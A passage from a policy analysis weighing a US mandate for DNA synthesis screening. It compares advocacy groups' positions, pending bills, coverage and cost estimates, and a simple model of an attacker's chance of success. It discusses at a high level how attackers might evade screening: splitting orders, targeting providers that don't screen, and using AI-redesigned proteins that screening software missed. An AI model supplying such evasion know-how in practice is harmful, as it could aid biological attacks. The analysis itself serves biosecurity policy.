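NTI's position was less clear in 2025. After an event on Capitol Hill that September, NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* called for enforceable standards and, near the end, for Congress to "require DNA synthesis screening". But the specific rule among its four recommendations applied only to federally funded researchers, who would have to buy from providers that screen. EBRC takes the same position. NTI also wanted a new national agency to coordinate biotechnology policy, because no single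 authority was in charge of biosecurity.

By 12 November 2026, a week after the White House published the new national policy, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had asked Congress to combine the Senate and House bills into one law. The law would cover every gene synthesis provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether the customer is American or foreign and regardless of who pays. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test and verify screening, including against AI-designed sequences.

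This plan keeps the national policy's testing system but changes whom it binds. The duty would fall on sellers, which settles a question the Johns Hopkins center's requests had left open. Like Gronvall in 2022, NTI includes resellers. It hopes the plan will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

### The open letter

The June 2026 letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, is the broadest statement of support for a mandate. Its signatories asked Congress to require sequence and customer screening before anyone ships synthetic nucleic acids or the equipment that makes them. Providers would also have to record each order and its sequence, so investigators could trace a threat that passed screening, including one a buyer had split into harmless-looking pieces.

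The letter is short and omits most of the points on which the groups disagree. It doesn't specify an enforcement agency, a test of whether a company's screening works, a minimum sequence length, or how long companies must keep records. Someone who shares EBRC's concern about standards and someone who wants a mandate immediately could both sign it.

The signatories wanted Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. If states all copied the same guidelines, they would avoid the patchwork Newsom had objected to. But agencies were already under orders to replace the main federal guideline, the 2024 framework, so a state that copied it would have had outdated requirements within months.

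The version of the *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* in GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, introduces the letter as a response to AI and biological weapons. The text is more cautious. It warns that AI may lower the knowledge barriers to making such weapons, but calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

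Inglesby signed, as did Becky Mackelprang, EBRC's director for security programs, and Christine Wormuth, NTI's president. Mallory Stewart and Christine Parthemore of the Council on Strategic Risks, where Stewart is chief executive, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. All of them are listed as individuals with their job titles, and no organization signed.

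The distinction between a signer's views and their organization's makes little difference for the Johns Hopkins center and NTI. The center had already backed S. 3741 in *CHS commends senators' new bill to create federal biotech security framework*. Wormuth wrote about her signature in the first person, but she did so on NTI's website alongside an account of NTI's work, and NTI itself asked for a law that November. Mackelprang's signature goes further than EBRC's three papers, although she compiled or led all of them. EBRC notes that its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of all its members, and one employee's signature is even weaker evidence of those views. The two signatures from the Council on Strategic Risks likewise show what its leaders think but don't commit the council.

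The listed industry support comes mostly from two companies. Of the eight main signatories who work for DNA synthesis companies, seven are at Twist Bioscience or Ansa Biotechnologies. They include James Diggans of Twist, who also chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Integrated DNA Technologies, a founding member of that consortium, has only one scientist on the list of additional names, and GenScript, another founder, does not appear.

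Companies that already screen also have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since it would force their cheaper rivals to screen too. Jason Gammack, Ansa's chief executive, openly acknowledges this in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Still, these companies know from experience what screening costs. The AI companies would bear almost none of that cost, so their support is weaker evidence that a screening law is practical.

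The table compares what each group has asked for, using the latest request where a group has changed its position. The Johns Hopkins center's entry also uses *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) to identify who would enforce the bill the center supports.

| | Who is bound | Who enforces | How to test performance | How to check customers |
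|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | All providers and equipment makers; some earlier requests bound buyers | Commerce, under the bill it supports; its staff have also suggested HHS | NIST standards and benchmarks | Providers screen all customers |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | All providers, resellers and benchtop makers | Commerce writes binding rules | NIST tests screeners, including with AI-designed sequences | Every seller checks customers, whoever funds them |
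| EBRC | Recipients of federal research money | Funding agencies, through grant and contract terms | Outside proficiency tests for sequence screening; declarations for the rest until tests exist | Identity for all orders, legitimacy for sequences of concern |
| Council on Strategic Risks | No known request for a mandate in its own name | None named | None named | 2024 paper on support for follow-up screening |
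| Open letter, signed by individuals | Providers and makers of synthesis machines | None named | None named | Legitimacy check before shipping, plus order records |

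## Would a law covering everyone work?

### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. It puts the duty to screen on "covered providers", meaning anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, or who makes synthesis equipment and sells it to them. The definition therefore includes foreign companies with customers in the United States, but not American companies' sales to foreign customers. Firms that buy DNA and resell it may also fall outside the definition, because the bill mentions resellers only in connection with equipment.

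The Department of Commerce would have a year from enactment to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Providers would check orders against Commerce's list of sequences of concern, and would verify who their customers are and whether they are legitimate. They would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders, without exposing customers' secrets, so that someone could notice an order split among several companies.

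Commerce would audit providers and red-team them at random intervals. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The text leaves unclear whether those caps apply per violation or in total.

The bill falls a little short of a universal mandate. Commerce would have to exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer screening, and could let providers offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. The bill does not expressly require record-keeping, which the June open letter asked for, or reporting of suspicious customers, which the November national policy requires. Commerce might decide that its power to write screening rules lets it impose these duties, but a company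 could challenge that in court.

According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's endorsers include Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), Ginkgo Bioworks and EBRC. In its papers, EBRC had asked only for a purchasing rule for federal grantees, so endorsing the bill brings it much closer to the position of the Johns Hopkins center and NTI. IDT's support also makes the industry backing broader than it appeared from the open letter. Another endorser, Aclid, sells screening services and would gain customers from a mandate.

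Members of the House introduced their own bill on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The bill's official title refers to nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Both bills were still pending in mid-November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for merging them, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January.

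A third bill has got further by requiring less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), or H.R. 3029, would have NIST study how to test screening and convene companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices. The House passed it in July, and it reached the Senate on the 21st, according to the tracker BillTrack50. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* describes the standards as voluntary and the bill as adding no "new federal mandates". H.R. 3029 could make a later mandate easier to enforce, but a company that doesn't screen could ignore the standards.

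Ansa's chief executive noted in The Scientist that California's AB 1864 sought requirements similar to those of S. 3741 within one state. But the bill's maximum penalty of $1,000 would hardly deter a company, and it relied on the now-defunct 2024 framework.

### How much goes unscreened

Supporters of a mandate cite several percentages that are easy to confuse. The Johns Hopkins center's 25% gap is the share of life sciences research without federal funding. It doesn't measure how many DNA orders come from private buyers or how many of those orders companies already screen.

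*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute, reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Amanda Mui's 2024 poster says instead that 20% of providers don't screen. The two figures may not both be right, because a few large companies fill most orders, so the share of orders screened can differ widely from the share of providers that screen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. The 30 or so leading providers that had publicly committed to screening by late 2025 would be only about 15% of these, though others may screen without having said so.

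For example, suppose 75 of 100 orders come from federally funded laboratories and 25 from private buyers. If providers screened only the customers they had to, 25 orders would go unchecked. Now suppose nine of ten providers screen everyone, while the tenth sells only to private buyers, screens none of them, and receives five of the orders. Then 95 orders get checked, although the federal rule covers only 75.

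An attacker needs only one order to go through. If they know that the tenth company doesn't screen, screening at the other nine won't stop them, and it matters little whether the tenth fills five orders a week or 25. So the 25% figure could overstate the share of orders that go unscreened and still understate the risk. A law would do a lot of good if it made the tenth company screen, but almost none if it only added paperwork at the other nine.

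Independent tests have found gaps in screening, including at companies that say they screen. A mandate therefore has to improve the checks as well as extend them to every company.

### Whether 80% of providers would be enough

The example assumes the attacker can find the tenth company. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this is often the weak point in the attacker's plan, and that screening by about 80% of providers could greatly reduce the risk. An attacker who can't tell which companies screen may be refused or reported to the police, or may decide not to try. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds several screening projects, wrote the essay.

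They developed the argument with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, in a model that follows an attacker from one attempt to the next. At each step the attacker may give up, find a company that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or be caught. In the model, screening by a few companies achieved almost nothing, but the benefits rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%.

In a simpler version, let *c* be the share of providers that screen and *e* the share of dangerous orders that those providers catch. If the attacker picks a provider at random, the chance that one order gets through is *p* = 1 − *c* × *e*. After each refusal, the attacker is arrested or gives up with probability *s*, and otherwise tries again. Their chance of eventually succeeding is *p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]. The table uses invented values of 90% for *e* and 50% for *s*.

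| Providers that screen | One random order gets through | Attacker eventually succeeds at random | Attacker eventually succeeds if they can identify companies that don't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

With these numbers, 80% coverage is much better than 30%, but going from 80% to 100% still cuts the attacker's chances by more than half. IFP accepts that 80% is not a special point and calls it a target rather than a threshold. Its curve bends more sharply, probably because its model also varies deterrence and the chance of arrest.

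The last column matters more because IFP's argument depends on uncertainty about who screens. IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that do, but the national policy will create such a list, since grantees need to know which companies they may buy from. Companies missing from the list may still screen, but an attacker would have far fewer companies to try. A universal mandate would help because an attacker would have to assume that any company selling to Americans might screen, even if compliance was imperfect.

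IFP's main real-world evidence comes from LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This supports the idea that hidden protection deters people, but car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up. Someone planning a single attack may need to take that risk only once or twice.

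### What screening costs, and what it is worth

Supporters most often cite a figure of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. It comes from British work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. IFP summarizes that work as showing a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures describe the same totals, screening would cost about £60 million a year and bring about £210 million in benefits. Those costs fall on government and researchers as well as companies, and they are larger than Hovde and colleagues' word "modest" might suggest.

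According to Hovde and colleagues, the analysis followed the British government's standard method and assumed screening of sequences over 50 base pairs. The benefits are the harm avoided from pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents, so they depend on how likely such an event is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so the probability can't be estimated from past attacks. If the true benefits were less than about 29% of the estimate, screening would cost more than it saved. An error of that size is quite possible for such a rare event, but the estimate could as easily be too low.

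Even the number of people who could carry out an attack is uncertain. Hovde and colleagues cite Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people could assemble a pandemic-capable virus. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the number who could engineer pandemic viruses at about 100,000. AI may raise the number, but the evidence so far is mixed. In a trial that IFP describes, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

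Hovde and colleagues expect the ratio to be broadly similar in the US, or better, because larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders. That is plausible for screening as a whole, but the US now has a national policy for federal grantees, so Congress has to weigh what a wider law would add. The extra cost and benefit would both be smaller than the British totals, and their ratio, which nobody seems to have estimated, could be quite different.

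The claim that a mandate would end undercutting holds up better. A company that skips screening saves mostly on customer checks, since free software can already screen sequences. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For a customer who orders only once, the human check would add roughly 7–20% to the price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%.

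If those savings hold up in practice, companies could more easily afford a mandate, but those that skip screening would also have less of a price advantage for it to remove. Investigating flagged orders would still cost money, and a company could save by screening badly, so the law would put companies on equal terms only if audits caught bad screening. Many leading US companies already meet such standards, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) pointed out when it welcomed S. 3741, so they would have little extra to pay.

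### Small companies, researchers and regulatory capture

A small provider has fewer orders over which to spread the cost of software, staff and audits. S. 3741 offers technical help on request and a grace period after a failed test, but no money and no exemption for small companies. A start-up without a large company's legal department is more likely to break the rules, and a $750,000 penalty could close it.

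Hovde and colleagues reply that small companies mostly make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor part of the cost. Many also work closely with each customer, and the government could accept light documentation of that instead of an automated system. This would work well for customer screening but less well for sequence screening, because a provider that knows its customer may still not know what every sequence does.

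They also interviewed providers and scientists, nearly all of whom named uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening as the biggest burden. Companies don't know how much to spend, and researchers don't know which orders will be delayed or what documents they will need. A clear national standard would help both groups, but a vague one would add the threat of a lawsuit without reducing the uncertainty.

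Universities already bear some of the burden. Esvelt credits the national policy with making misuse harder but expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to Wang. S. 3741 would keep a purchasing rule and extend it to anyone who receives federal funds, not only those with life sciences grants. Faster review for established institutions would spare many researchers repeated questions, but independent scientists and new companies would probably still face the full check.

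Supporters disagree about the risk of regulatory capture. Mehta and Hopkins treat it as a real danger, while Hovde and colleagues say few experts consider it serious. Hovde and colleagues describe the market as fragmented and competitive, but also write that about four companies control a significant part of the bulk business. Two of those four, Twist and IDT, endorsed S. 3741. Their support is a reason to let small companies meet the standard with free tools, and to watch whether Commerce writes rules that only a large company's system could satisfy, but it doesn't make the bill a bad one.

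### Foreign companies

S. 3741 covers foreign providers that sell to Americans, but the Attorney General would find it hard to collect damages from a company with no US assets, so the bill relies on foreign providers wanting to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is only one company, but it is direct evidence that an American purchasing rule can change behavior abroad.

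The reach of the effect depends on how much Americans buy. Hovde and colleagues put the US share of the world market at 55%, but Mehta and Hopkins put American buyers at only 30–40% of purchases, which is the more relevant measure. Hovde and colleagues report that only one Chinese company had attested to the 2024 framework as of January 2026, although others said they screened.

By IFP's count, the US has 25% of gene-length providers, China 33% and the EU 11%. Mandates in the US and the EU would cover only 36% of providers by location, and adding China would bring the total to 69%, still short of IFP's target of 80%. A US law could cover more of the providers available to attackers in the United States, because it would apply to every company that ships to them. It would do less to stop an attacker abroad who orders from a local company, and a pandemic that began there could still reach Americans.

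NTI's proposal would also make companies screen their foreign customers. This would close a gap in S. 3741, but foreign rivals could again undercut these companies in markets where the rivals don't have to screen. The EU, Britain and New Zealand are considering their own screening requirements, which would reduce that problem.

### Machines already sold, NIST's workload and AI-designed sequences

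A duty on sellers does not cover benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own, which was one of Gigi Gronvall's reservations about the national policy. IFP replies that few of these machines are in use today and that building controls into new ones is far easier than adding them to thousands of old ones, which favors acting soon. S. 3741 lets Commerce decide whether a manufacturer must check only the buyer or every sequence the machine makes, whereas the national policy already requires a check before each job.

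The more immediate problem may be whether NIST has enough money and time. Drew Endy doubts that its funding for the national policy is certain, and he points out in Wang's article how little time it has. S. 3741 would give NIST more work, including guidelines for judging new sequences, but authorize no funds. H.R. 3029 would authorize $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, but the money would come from funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. A mandate without enough money for testing could end up much like the 2024 framework, under which companies vouched for their own compliance.

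AI-designed sequences are a different problem. IFP cites a study in *Science* in which AI tools from around 2023 could redesign proteins so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software, and in laboratory tests a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working. IFP concludes that getting more companies to screen is more urgent, because an attacker doesn't need AI if some companies don't screen at all. It expects the margin of safety to shrink as AI improves.

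S. 3741 would partly address this by having NIST develop prototype models that predict what a sequence does and by letting Commerce add new threats to its list quickly. But the screening requirement would still be based on that list, and a newly designed sequence won't be on it. Commerce could write the list to include dangerous functions as well as known sequences, if NIST can develop a reliable test for them. The record-keeping requested in the open letter would also help investigators if such a sequence got through screening.
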